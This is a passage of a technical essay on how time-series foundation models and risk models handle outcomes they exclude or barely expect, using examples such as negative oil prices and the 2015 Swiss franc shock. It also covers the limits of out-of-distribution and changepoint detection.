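*z* = asinh((*x* − *μ*) / *σ*)

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the history. With a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $4, a price of zero becomes −2.31, minus $37.63 becomes −3.36 and minus $100 becomes −4.09. Extreme values therefore have less influence on training but stay distinct, whereas Kronos's clip would turn all three into −5.

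To produce a forecast, the software reverses the calculation:

*x* = *μ* + *σ* sinh(*z*)

As with electricity prices, the result has no fixed floor or ceiling. Changing *z* by 0.1 moves the forecast by 40 cents near the mean and by almost $6 near −$37.63.

Chronos-2 predicts 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, rather than a distribution of a fixed shape. The 1% quantile is the value the outcome should fall below one time in a hundred. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) explain in the extended *Chronos-2* report that the 1% and 99% levels improve coverage of rare events. Many earlier foundation models stopped at 10% and 90%, and TimesFM-3 still does.

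Other designs avoid fixed bins in other ways. LLMTime, an earlier method, writes each number as a string of digits and gives it to an ordinary language model. *Time Series as Language* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite set of codes for the shape of a series but stores its scale exactly, as a 32-bit number. For long series, that scale comes from the first 128 values. The model must still use the finite codes to represent a later move far outside the range of those values, so it may be unable to reproduce the move even though the scale is stored exactly.

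The table compares the lowest forecast each type of model can make from an oil price history with a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $4.

| Forecaster | Lowest possible forecast |
|---|---|
| Random forest trained on price levels | The lowest price in its training data |
| Network with a softplus or log-normal output | Just above $0 |
| TimesFM-3 with its benchmark settings | $0 |
| Kronos | No stated limit, but its training targets stop at $0 |
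| Chronos, given price levels | −$300 |
| Chronos-2 | No fixed limit |

### Values that a model can represent but does not expect

Chronos has more than 2,000 bins below zero, and its output layer always gives each of them some probability. Strictly speaking, then, it never excluded a negative oil price. But if the price history is all positive, it may give those bins almost no probability.

The training data make this likely. Nine-tenths of the series used to train Chronos were blends of real series, made by rescaling up to three of them and taking a weighted average. When the original series are all non-negative, as with sales or traffic counts, the blend is non-negative too. The other tenth were artificial series that varied around zero, so the training data did include some that went from positive to negative. But the training loss does not account for the distance between bins, so a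 network trained to expect prices just above zero does not automatically learn that a price just below zero is nearly the same.

For most series that have never been negative, such as sales, the network is right not to forecast negative values. But it cannot reliably distinguish these series from oil prices, which can fall below zero, using the numbers alone.

Sampling can remove the little probability a model still gives to unlikely outcomes. In their benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues drew 20 possible futures from Chronos for each series. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand probability at a given step has a 98% chance of not appearing at that step in any of them. Shi and colleagues used stricter settings for Kronos's price forecasts. A temperature of 0.6 shifted probability from unlikely codes to likely ones, so a code that was a thousandth as likely as the top code became a hundred-thousandth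 as likely. They also sampled only from the most likely codes that together made up 90% of the probability. Every other code had a probability of zero in the forecast, even if the network gave it some weight.

Quantile forecasts have a different limit, which is that they don't describe outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles. The lowest quantile Chronos-2 gives is 1%, a level that daily prices should fall below two or three times a year if the forecast is accurate. By April 2020 the oil contract had traded for about 9,300 days and settled below zero on one of them, so a perfectly accurate 1% quantile could have stayed above zero throughout. A user who wants to price a put struck at zero therefore has to guess the shape of the tail below that quantile.

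Training adds little information about that tail. The quantile loss pushes a forecast down by the same amount whether the outcome was slightly or far below it. A settlement of minus $37.63 therefore moves the 1% quantile no more than a settlement of minus $5 would, if both are below the forecast.

### Tests on financial and simulated series

Tests of these models mostly measure average accuracy, and a model with narrow output limits can score very well on that. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025, updated November 2026) is the largest financial test. It covers daily share returns over 34 years in 94 countries and regions, and compares conventional methods with foundation models used as released, fine-tuned on financial data, or trained from scratch on financial data. It then simulates a portfolio that each day buys the shares with the best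 forecasts and sells short those with the worst. The table shows US results, before trading costs, for models given the previous 512 days of data. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk.

| Model | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 46.98% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on financial data | 36.84% | 5.42 |
| Chronos, as released | 20.17% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on financial data | Close to zero | 0.07 or less |

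With only five days of history, the released Chronos had an out-of-sample *R*<sup>2</sup> of −46.86%, compared with −0.25% for CatBoost. A negative *R*<sup>2</sup> means the forecasts were worse than a simple benchmark. A version of TimesFM trained on worldwide returns and company data beat CatBoost, with a Sharpe ratio of 7.62. At a trading cost of 0.4%, every model in the cost comparison lost money.

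CatBoost builds its forecasts from trees, so its output has a minimum and a maximum, but it still beat most of the networks. Daily share returns rarely get near those limits, and a portfolio based on rankings depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the worst share is ranked last, it doesn't matter whether the model forecast a fall of 5% or 50%. A broker setting deposits, however, needs to know how large the fall could be.

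*Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (Das, Goyal and Yadav, 2026) tested Chronos-2 on ten US Treasury rates and seven large technology-related shares from 2000 to 2025. The model forecast one and three months ahead, first using each series alone and then using all the series of the same kind together. Joint forecasting reduced the average percentage error from 8.4% to 7.1% for shares and from 12.3% to 5.0% for Treasury rates.

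The result for Treasury rates is hard to believe. When the rates were forecast jointly, the typical error for the ten-year rate was 0.034 percentage points, and that rate often moves further in a single day. An error this small could result from a mistake that gave the model later values of the other rates. The paper argues against leakage, but only in the data that Chronos-2 learned from, not in the design of the test. The forecasts from single series are more plausible. They also show how percentage errors mislead near zero, since the three-month rate had by far the largest percentage error, 32%, although its error in percentage points was the smallest of the ten.

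Simulated data avoid leaked history, because the series did not exist when the developers trained the models. Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with between 24 and 200 past values each, and asked for forecasts 12 steps ahead. For each of the 36 combinations of process and length, they divided each model's error by that of the best method compared. The table shows each model's worst ratio.

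| Model | Largest error relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.18 |
| Automatic ARIMA, a standard statistical method | 2.22 |
| TiRex | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt, a successor to Chronos without the bins | 3.06 |

TimesFM-3 was not always the most accurate model, but it was never far behind. On one seasonal process, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 when given at least four full cycles of data. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained the outcome 80–83% of the time on average, but coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across individual combinations. On forecasts 25 to 48 steps ahead, all three foundation models in the test predicted a decline in a series that had levelled off.

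The benchmark settings, which include the floor at zero, reduced TimesFM-3's worst result from 1.31 to 1.27. The test could hardly have shown harm from the floor, because none of the nine processes represents a price that falls below zero. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also kept most of the series near 100 so that percentage errors would make sense.

One process did include many zeros, imitating demand for a product that sells only occasionally, and a floor at zero is correct for such a product. The statistical methods used bell-curve intervals that put some probability on negative demand, and their quantile forecasts had a loss of 0.34 to 0.38. TimesFM-3 had a loss of 0.29 to 0.33. Taking the quantiles directly from past values, which can never give a negative number for such a product, did slightly better than TimesFM-3.

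## Training on one regime and forecasting the next

A model with no limits on its output can still treat an outcome as practically impossible if something prevented that outcome throughout the training period. From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the price of a euro from falling below 1.20 francs. On 15 January 2015 it announced that it would stop, and the euro fell that day from 1.201 to 1.028 francs. Even a log-normal model allows a rate of 1.028, because it allows any positive rate, but most of the standard models of currency risk gave such a fall almost no probability.

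### How the ceiling hid the risk

The SNB held the rate by selling francs for euros. When demand for francs rose, the bank bought more euros, so the exchange rate hardly moved. On each of the seven trading days before the announcement, the rate changed by 0.02% or less.

Most risk models estimate tomorrow's risk from recent price changes. One of the simplest, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), updates its estimate every day:

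*σ*<sup>2</sup><sub>*t*+1</sub> = 0.94 *σ*<sup>2</sup><sub>*t*</sub> + 0.06 *r*<sup>2</sup><sub>*t*</sub>

Here *σ<sub>t</sub>* is the estimated standard deviation for day *t*, and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the percentage change that day. If the rate doesn't move, the last term is zero and the estimate falls by 3%, so it halves after about 22 such days. The estimated risk therefore kept falling until the day the ceiling ended.

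In *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, Danielsson (2015) applied six standard methods to about 1,000 days of euro–franc data. The table shows detailed results from a companion web page with the same title (2015). "Daily risk" is the loss that a €1,000 portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred.

| Method | Daily risk, 15 January | Daily risk, 19 January | Probability of the fall | Expected frequency |
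|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | €14.04 | €14.90 | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| Moving average | €11.42 | €16.19 | 1.5 × 10<sup>-220</sup> | Once in 10<sup>217</sup> years |
| EWMA | €1.59 | €89.36 | Zero after rounding | Never |
| GARCH | €1.71 | €123.48 | Zero after rounding | Never |
| Student-t GARCH | €2.10 | €218.01 | 2.9 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | Once in 13.9 million years |
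| Extreme value theory | €13.90 | €15.89 | 3.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | Once in 109 years |

The moving average fits a bell curve to the whole period. GARCH resembles EWMA but estimates its weights from the data, and the Student-t version uses a curve with heavier tails than the bell curve. Extreme value theory fits a separate curve to only the largest moves. Danielsson's column gives a different figure for Student-t GARCH, once in 2.1 million years, and neither page explains why.

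The two zeros are probabilities too small for standard software to store. EWMA's daily risk of €1.59 implies a standard deviation of 0.07%, so the fall was about 227 standard deviations and had a probability of roughly 10<sup>-11,000</sup> under that model. Only historical simulation strictly excluded the fall, because it reuses past daily changes and so cannot produce a loss bigger than the worst in its data.

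Extreme value theory looks much better than the other methods, but its answer depends heavily on the data. The 1,000 days of data reached back to early 2011, before the ceiling, when the franc moved a lot. With only the last 500 days, the method estimated that such a fall would happen once in 4,880 years. With data ending in December 2012, it estimated once in 2,790 years. The companion page concludes that these changes make no material difference, which is fair for the other methods but not for extreme value theory, the only one that gave a believable figure.

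The methods also gave different estimates of daily risk before the event. The highest was 8.8 times the lowest, mainly because some methods still gave full weight to 2011 and others gave it almost none. A bank that compared the estimates could have seen that its risk figure depended on whether it expected the calm to last.

### After the jump

Four days later, EWMA's estimate of daily risk was 56 times higher. The Student-t GARCH estimate rose from €2.10 to €218.01, more than the portfolio lost on 15 January. That estimate implied that a fall larger than that day's would happen more often than one day in a hundred.

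Danielsson considers this as worrying as the low estimates beforehand. The euro fell so far because the SNB had kept it above the price the market would have set. Once the rate had jumped to the market price, that gap was gone and could not cause another fall of the same size. Danielsson adds that the jump was more informative about other currencies that central banks were still holding at a fixed rate.

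The franc was probably still riskier than it had been under the ceiling, because the SNB was no longer damping its movements. The euro fell another 1.5% on 16 January. A sensible estimate would have been well above €1.59 and well below €89. The formula could not produce such an estimate because its only input is the size of past changes, and it treats a change caused by the end of a policy like any other change.

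### Putting the central bank in the model

Danielsson argues that the analysis should have included the SNB's policy. The ceiling held only because the bank kept intervening at increasing cost, so there was some chance that it would stop, and if it did, a large jump was inevitable.

Suppose an analyst in early January had put the chance of the ceiling ending at 10% a year, or 0.04% a day, and expected a 15% fall if it did. The risk measure in the table would barely have changed, because it doesn't include the size of losses on the worst 1% of days, and this estimate of the daily chance is far below 1%. Expected shortfall, the average loss on those worst days, would have risen from €1.82 to almost €8 under EWMA. Directly calculating the loss if the ceiling ended would have given €150. Adding the policy to the model therefore helps only if the bank also reports a risk measure that changes as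 a result.

The 10% is a judgment that nobody could have derived from the exchange rate data under the ceiling, and it is easy to choose a good number in hindsight. According to Risk.net's *SNB's Danthine: traders wrong to paint Sfr surge as black swan*, Jean-Pierre Danthine, the SNB's vice-chairman, called market participants "narrow-minded" for suggesting that the surge was impossible to predict, and said it had been "absolutely certain" that the bank would end the policy. But traders could know that the policy would end someday without knowing when. It lasted more than three years, and the SNB could not announce the end date in advance because traders would have bought francs immediately. Danielsson accepts that the announcement surprised almost everybody.

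One surprise is also only weak evidence against a forecast of once in 109 years, since events that rare do sometimes happen, but it is overwhelming evidence against a probability of 10<sup>-220</sup>. Anyone in the market could have rejected that number without hindsight, because on 14 January everyone knew that the SNB was holding the rate and that it could stop.

Information about a policy announcement is easier to use when the announcement's date is public. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, gave a pretrained forecasting network information about when conditions might change. This improved its volatility forecasts around the US Federal Reserve's interest rate announcements, without retraining. The Fed schedules these announcements in advance, whereas the SNB's announcement came without warning.

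### House prices in mortgage ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, models for rating US mortgage securities had a similar weakness. These securities pay investors from a pool of home loans. Junior investors take the first losses, so senior investors lose money only if the pool's total losses are very large. In one 2006 Citigroup deal that the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC, 2011) examined, about 78% of the securities had the top rating, triple-A.

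The rating agency Moody's simulated each loan under many scenarios for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. On average, house prices rose in these scenarios, and the model put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's never increased that weight, even as prices reached unprecedented levels. Jay Siegel, who helped develop the model, told the commission that the statistics might have covered falls in some states, but that the national fall was worse than they implied.

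A pool of mortgages from many states protects investors only if house prices do not fall everywhere at once. Suppose there are ten regions, each with a 5% chance of a severe fall. If the falls are independent, the chance that all ten happen together is about one in ten trillion. If a single cause produces all of them, it is 5%. An analyst whose data contain only regional falls could easily choose something close to the first figure, even with the correct 5% for each region.

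Unlike the currency models, Moody's process let people correct the output. Roger Stein, a managing director, told the FCIC that "the model has to contemplate events for which there is no data." Moody's built a separate model for subprime loans only after the housing market had peaked. Its staff recognised that the stress scenarios were too mild and gave extra weight to the worst one, in part by multiplying the single worst simulated case by a factor. This reduced the share of each deal that got a triple-A rating, but it still relied on staff choosing the right factor. Moody's downgraded parts of the Citigroup deal within a year of its issue, and eventually all of it.

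The FCIC also criticises Moody's for not taking enough account of worsening loan quality. But Gerardi, Willen and colleagues found in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* that looser lending standards alone cannot explain the rise in foreclosures, and that the data available at the time were good enough to show that a large fall in house prices would raise foreclosures sharply. An investor could therefore have calculated the consequences of a national fall without knowing how likely it was, just as a bank could have calculated its loss if the Swiss ceiling ended.

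### Accuracy by regime

A good average score can also hide large errors made when conditions change, because ordinary periods make up most of a test. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, measured this with traffic speeds from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They tested three foundation models on sensors that often recorded congestion, and classified each forecast period as free-flowing if speeds stayed above 55 mph, congested if they stayed below 25 mph, and in transition otherwise.

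The networks were compared with a simple historical baseline, which takes the current speed at a sensor and draws its forecasts from the speeds that followed similar readings in the training data. The table shows the Bay Area results for forecasts an hour ahead.

| Method | Average error | Average error in transitions | Coverage of 90% intervals in transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 3.07 mph | 11.04 mph | 65.0% |
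| Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 mph | 11.11 mph | 54.9% |
| Moirai | 3.09 mph | 11.33 mph | 71.6% |
| Historical baseline | 3.11 mph | 11.05 mph | 81.7% |

Errors in free-flowing traffic were between 1 and 1.5 mph, which implies that transitions made up less than a fifth of the test. In Los Angeles the baseline's coverage in transitions was also good, at about 82%, but its average error was 12.9 mph, about twice that of the networks.

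Wang and colleagues blame the networks' low coverage on the shape of their forecasts. A road moving at 55 mph at 6:45 in the morning may stay near that speed or drop to 15 mph once a bottleneck forms. The networks' intervals centre on 30 to 45 mph, speeds at which traffic rarely stays for long. Two methods that only widen the intervals raised coverage by at most about three percentage points. Replacing some of the network's simulated outcomes with draws from the historical data raised Chronos-Bolt's Bay Area coverage from 54.9% to 71.2%. This is like adding a catch-all distribution, but with its weight and shape taken from past changes of regime. It also made the intervals 50–80% wider.

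The coverage figures may make the networks look worse than they are, because the study grouped periods by what traffic did after the forecast. Suppose a clear road has a 5% chance of congestion in the next hour. A correct 90% interval could exclude congestion, and so miss every time it formed, but still contain the outcome at least 90% of the time overall. Coverage of 55% in transitions therefore does not prove that the intervals were wrong. The gap between the networks and the baseline is better evidence because both were tested on the same periods, although any method with wider intervals would also have done well. A fairer test would group periods using only information available at the time of the forecast. *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar design, which sorts days into calm, intermediate and stress regimes using rolling windows of market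 data.

Traffic also changes regime every day, so the historical baseline had many examples of regime changes. It would have had no such examples if applied to the franc under the ceiling.

Several studies of financial volatility find that the best forecasting model depends on the regime. In *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026), a neural network was the most accurate model for all six assets in calm markets, while two versions of GARCH did best in turbulent ones. *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning* (2026) also finds that the best conventional model was a GARCH variant when volatility was high, and HAR, a regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month, when markets were calm. Language models that had no information about the regime reacted too little to sudden rises in volatility.

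The largest of these comparisons found less change, with the ranking staying mostly the same. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, tested 17 models on 50 assets and split the results at March 2020, when the pandemic hit US markets. The main exception was a group of HAR models with extra inputs calculated from five-minute price changes. One of them, HARQ, had the lowest loss in weekly forecasts before the split and the third-highest loss after it, even though Brini refitted these models on a rolling window of 1,000 days. Brini's explanation is that the extra inputs become noisier when volatility is high. A developer who chose a model on data up to February 2020 could therefore have picked one of the worst for the years that followed.

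### Time to recovery

Errors right after a change may be unavoidable, so some researchers want to measure how quickly a model gets over them. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error*, argue that a model that sees only a series' past values cannot foresee an outside intervention, such as a policy change, however much data it has. They propose judging models by time to recovery (TTR):

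TTR = min { *k* ≥ 1 : *E*(*t<sub>I</sub>* + *k*) ≤ *E*<sub>baseline</sub> }

Here *t<sub>I</sub>* is the time of the break, *E* is the model's error at a given time, and *E*<sub>baseline</sub> is its average error in a stable period before the break. TTR is the number of steps until the error first returns to that level.

As defined, the measure can record a recovery that never happened. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so its average error before the break is 0.8. After the break, its forecasts are permanently off by 2. Random noise still has an 11% chance each day of bringing the error below 0.8, so the model will probably be counted as recovered within six days without adapting at all. Averaging the error over several days would fix this, but even a perfect model might then never count as recovered if the new regime is noisier. In the last days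 of the Swiss ceiling, a forecast of no change was never wrong by more than 0.02%, which no model could match for a freely traded currency.

TTR also ignores the size of the loss. A model that returned to normal the day after the ceiling ended would get the best possible score, 1, although the loss had already happened. The measure is better suited to a business that forecasts continuously and can tolerate a bad week, such as a retailer, than to a broker whose customers may owe more than they have after one day.

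Dai and colleagues also claim that training one network on unrelated fields makes it worse at handling change, because a spike in a share price and a spike in a heart trace have nothing in common. Ross (2026), in *On foundation models for time series*, replies that they offer no experiments to support this. The evidence Ross reviews is mixed. In one experiment, training a small network on every available dataset improved forecasts for only about half of them and made forecasts much worse for two. On a popular benchmark, traditional methods matched or beat the foundation models in 17 of 100 tasks. But Ross finds that foundation models do especially well on some series whose behaviour changes over time, which is where Dai and colleagues expect them to fail.

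Bulut (2026) ran a controlled test of recovery in *Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts*, using simulated pairs of return histories, each 256 returns long. Both histories in a pair had the same recent returns and the same probabilities for the next one. The older returns followed the current pattern in one history and the opposite pattern in the other, so that, for example, rises had tended to follow falls instead of other rises. Any difference between the two forecasts had to come from the older returns.

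All five foundation models in the test, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, could learn a stable pattern. But when the pattern was strong, conflicting older data made every model less likely to beat a forecast of zero, in all 30 comparisons. The models recovered slowly and unevenly. In simulations with realistic market noise, Chronos-2 beat zero in 64% of cases 128 returns after one kind of reversal, but in 44% after the opposite kind. A simple regression on the latest 65 returns beat zero in 99.5% of cases 64 returns after either reversal, when all its data came from the new regime. The regression had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of pattern that the simulation used. 16 returns after a reversal, when most of its data still came from the old regime, it did worse than a forecast of zero on average.

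How much history a method uses also matters when the level of a series shifts. *SynForecast* (2026) compares forecasts for simulated monthly series with and without a sudden jump. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was badly affected by a jump within that window and almost unaffected by an earlier one. A statistical method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy after any jump six or more months back, but a jump exactly six months back affected it much less than it affected the network.

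Giving models less history did not help on real data, although these results might suggest it would. When Bulut cut the history from 256 returns to 64 for 56 assets between January 2025 and September 2026, the average error rose by 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points for all five models. With either length, every model did worse than a forecast of zero.

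## What out-of-distribution detection catches and misses

A model that adapts slowly to a new regime does less harm if its users get a warning that conditions have changed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to give that warning by flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Most detectors give each input a single score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Developers rarely have examples of what will go wrong, so they usually set the threshold using familiar data, for example by choosing one that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs.

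### Three kinds of score

One common score measures the uncertainty of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. The network calculates a number *z<sub>c</sub>* for each class *c*, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

*p<sub>c</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>c</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup>

The score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability the network assigns to any class. The detector flags an input when this score is low, meaning that the network assigns no class a high probability.

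Another score measures distance. Just before its last layer, the network describes each input by a list of numbers called features. The developer records the average features *μ<sub>c</sub>* of each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new input with features *e*, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *c* is

(*e* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*e* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)

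With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the class average. The detector flags an input that is far from even the nearest class.

The third kind of score comes from a generative model, which learns a probability density for the inputs themselves. The detector flags inputs to which the model assigns a low density, also called a low likelihood.

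### A network that cannot tell dogs from cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that classifier-based detectors do not test what their users care about, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Softmax scores measure the network's uncertainty among its own classes, and distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are. An input from an entirely different distribution can still be classified confidently and have ordinary features.

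In one experiment, researchers trained a network to label pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out pictures of dogs. The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The score for dogs was 0.537. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks using only features that dogs mostly share, so its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely.

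A dog is an excluded outcome for this network because none of the network's three labels is correct for it. The detector failed because it used features the network had learned for those three labels.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a better detector could have used the same features. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas a real detector never gets to train on both. If even the oracle confuses the two groups, the features probably lack the necessary information. On a hard set of images from new classes, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect with the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat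 boundary, and a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining images.

Useful features are also hard to find among useless ones. Keeping only the most informative combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

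Softmax scores can flag familiar images as unfamiliar and accept unfamiliar images as familiar. A photograph that shows objects from several classes makes the network unsure, even though it is ordinary training material. The AUROC for telling such photographs from images of new classes was only about 0.6. In a comparison of 14 networks, thresholds on softmax scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

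A model trained with an extra class for "anything else" can still miss inputs unlike the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues added such a class to a network that sorted keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice. Ensembles, larger networks and combined scores did not solve the problem either, although larger networks with more varied training did improve detection. Li and colleagues accept that these detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but their evidence shows that a good result gives little assurance about kinds of input the benchmark left out.

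### When the unfamiliar input looks more likely

Generative models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to the kind they were trained on, even though they seem better suited to the task because they estimate how probable an input is. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives the example of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the model needed 3.48 bits per number to encode new pictures of the same kind but only 2.44 for photographs of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the house-number photographs had the higher likelihood by about 3,200 bits per picture.

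Misspecification can cause this. In an example from the same paper, the data form two narrow clusters, centered at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting single bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so it gives its highest density to 0. That value almost never occurs, because it is ten of the clusters' standard deviations from either center.

Even a correct model of the familiar data may not be the best detector. Li and colleagues consider familiar data from a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact model of the familiar data gives low probability to values far below 0, so the detector flags them even though they are almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far below 0, gives lower probability to larger values and reaches 0.92.

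Song and colleagues found that unfamiliar pictures were easier to detect in whole batches. When their network rescaled its internal values using the average and variance of the current batch instead of those from training, the encoding length of familiar pictures barely changed, at 3.51 bits, while that of pictures of house numbers rose to 11.10 bits. The method works only if many unfamiliar inputs arrive together.

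### Density depends on the units

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that low density is not even a fixed property of an event. If *x* is a price and *f* is an invertible change of units, such as taking logarithms of positive prices, the density in the new units is

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*f*(*x*)) = *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

Density rises where the new scale squeezes values together and falls where it spreads them apart. The slope of the logarithm at a price *x* is 1/*x*, so the density of the log price equals *x* times the density of the price.

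Suppose oil prices follow a log-normal distribution with a median of $50 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log price, and that an analyst knows this exactly. Measured in dollars, a price of $20 has 3.6 times the density of $110. Measured in log price, $110 has 1.5 times the density of $20. If the detector accepts the 95% of outcomes with the highest density, the result also depends on the scale:

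| Scale | Prices the detector accepts |
|---|---|
| Dollars | $13.08 to $115.90 |
| Log price | $18.77 to $133.22 |

Two detectors using the same perfect model would have disagreed about the settlement of $18.27 on 17 April 2020, with the one on the dollar scale treating it as ordinary and the one on the log scale flagging it as an outlier.

Other changes of units have more extreme effects. If the analyst replaces each price by its percentile, every value has the same density, so the detector has no basis for flagging anything. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking by density. With two or more variables, it can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. An analyst would not choose such a transformation on purpose, but even the standard choices of dollars and logarithms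 give different results.

One remedy is to divide the density of ordinary data by a second density that describes anomalies. Changing the units multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the user has to state what the anomalies might look like. An analyst who expects corrupted messages will choose a different second density from one who expects full storage tanks, so their detectors will flag different prices.

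Le Lan and Dinh assume that every possible value has a positive density. An outcome that the model excludes is easier to detect in one respect, because its density is zero and any threshold would flag it. For example, a log-normal model of a price in dollars gives minus $37.63 a density of zero. The difficulty is getting the price to the detector in dollars.

### Detectors that inherit the exclusion

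A detector that works on the model's own representation of the data can only use the information that representation keeps. If the detector takes log prices as inputs, for example, a negative price has no real logarithm, so the detector has no value to score. The software may then return "not a number" (NaN), and under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any test of whether NaN is above or below a threshold returns false. A rule that flags inputs whose density is below a threshold would therefore not flag the negative price.

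Clipping can hide an extreme event from an out-of-distribution detector. Kronos, for example, clips its inputs at five standard deviations, so a price just beyond that limit and one many times further out give the network the same input. No score based on that input can distinguish them, so the detector has to check the raw value before any transformation.

Even a detector with the raw data may have nothing unusual to flag until it is too late, because it examines the model's inputs, while an excluded outcome is a possible output. For example, the franc's exchange rate barely moved in the days before the ceiling ended. Those inputs closely resembled the data from the ceiling period, so they would not have triggered a detector trained on that period before the jump.

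A detector can also correctly flag unusual data without revealing that the model excludes a possible outcome. Oil prices fell steeply in March 2020, and many detectors would have flagged the fall. But the flag would have been the same whether or not the model allowed negative prices.

### Watching a stream for changes

Some methods collect evidence over time instead of judging each input separately. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. For each possible run length, the algorithm predicts the next value from the data in that run, then multiplies the run length's weight by the probability the prediction gave to the actual value. It also moves part of the weight, set by how often the user expects changes, to a new run that starts from the prior.

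Adams and MacKay applied Bayesian online changepoint detection to daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975, expecting a change about once every 250 trading days. They plot the estimated run lengths, or time since the last change, beside events such as the 1973 oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation, but they do not count false alarms or measure delays.

This algorithm would have put nearly all its weight on a new run as soon as the Swiss ceiling ended, because a 14% fall is less improbable under almost any new run than under the quiet one before it. But the loss would already have happened, since the algorithm needed the fall to detect the change. If the user assumes log-normal prices, a negative oil price has zero probability under every run length, including a run that has just begun. Because the algorithm only detects changes in the parameters of the model it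 was given, it can't detect that a different model is needed.

Out-of-distribution detection can also flag an isolated bad value as a change. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) notes that one distant outlier may look like two changes, one just before it and one just after, and uses a heavy-tailed distribution to reduce the problem. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) instead changes the update rule to limit outliers' influence.

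A recent version of the Bayesian approach mainly aims to reduce computation. The exact calculation gets slower as possible change dates accumulate, and the usual shortcut is to drop the least likely ones. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) instead merges neighboring dates that imply similar new regimes, which keeps the amount of computation constant and estimates the date of the change more accurately. It raises an alarm when a change explains the data sufficiently better than no change does. It can handle trends and seasonal patterns, but it assumes that the noise follows a bell curve.

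Conformal test martingales need no such assumption about the shape of the data. They rank each new value among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed and the order of the data carries no information, every rank is equally likely, whatever the distribution. The method places imaginary bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and growing winnings are evidence of a change.

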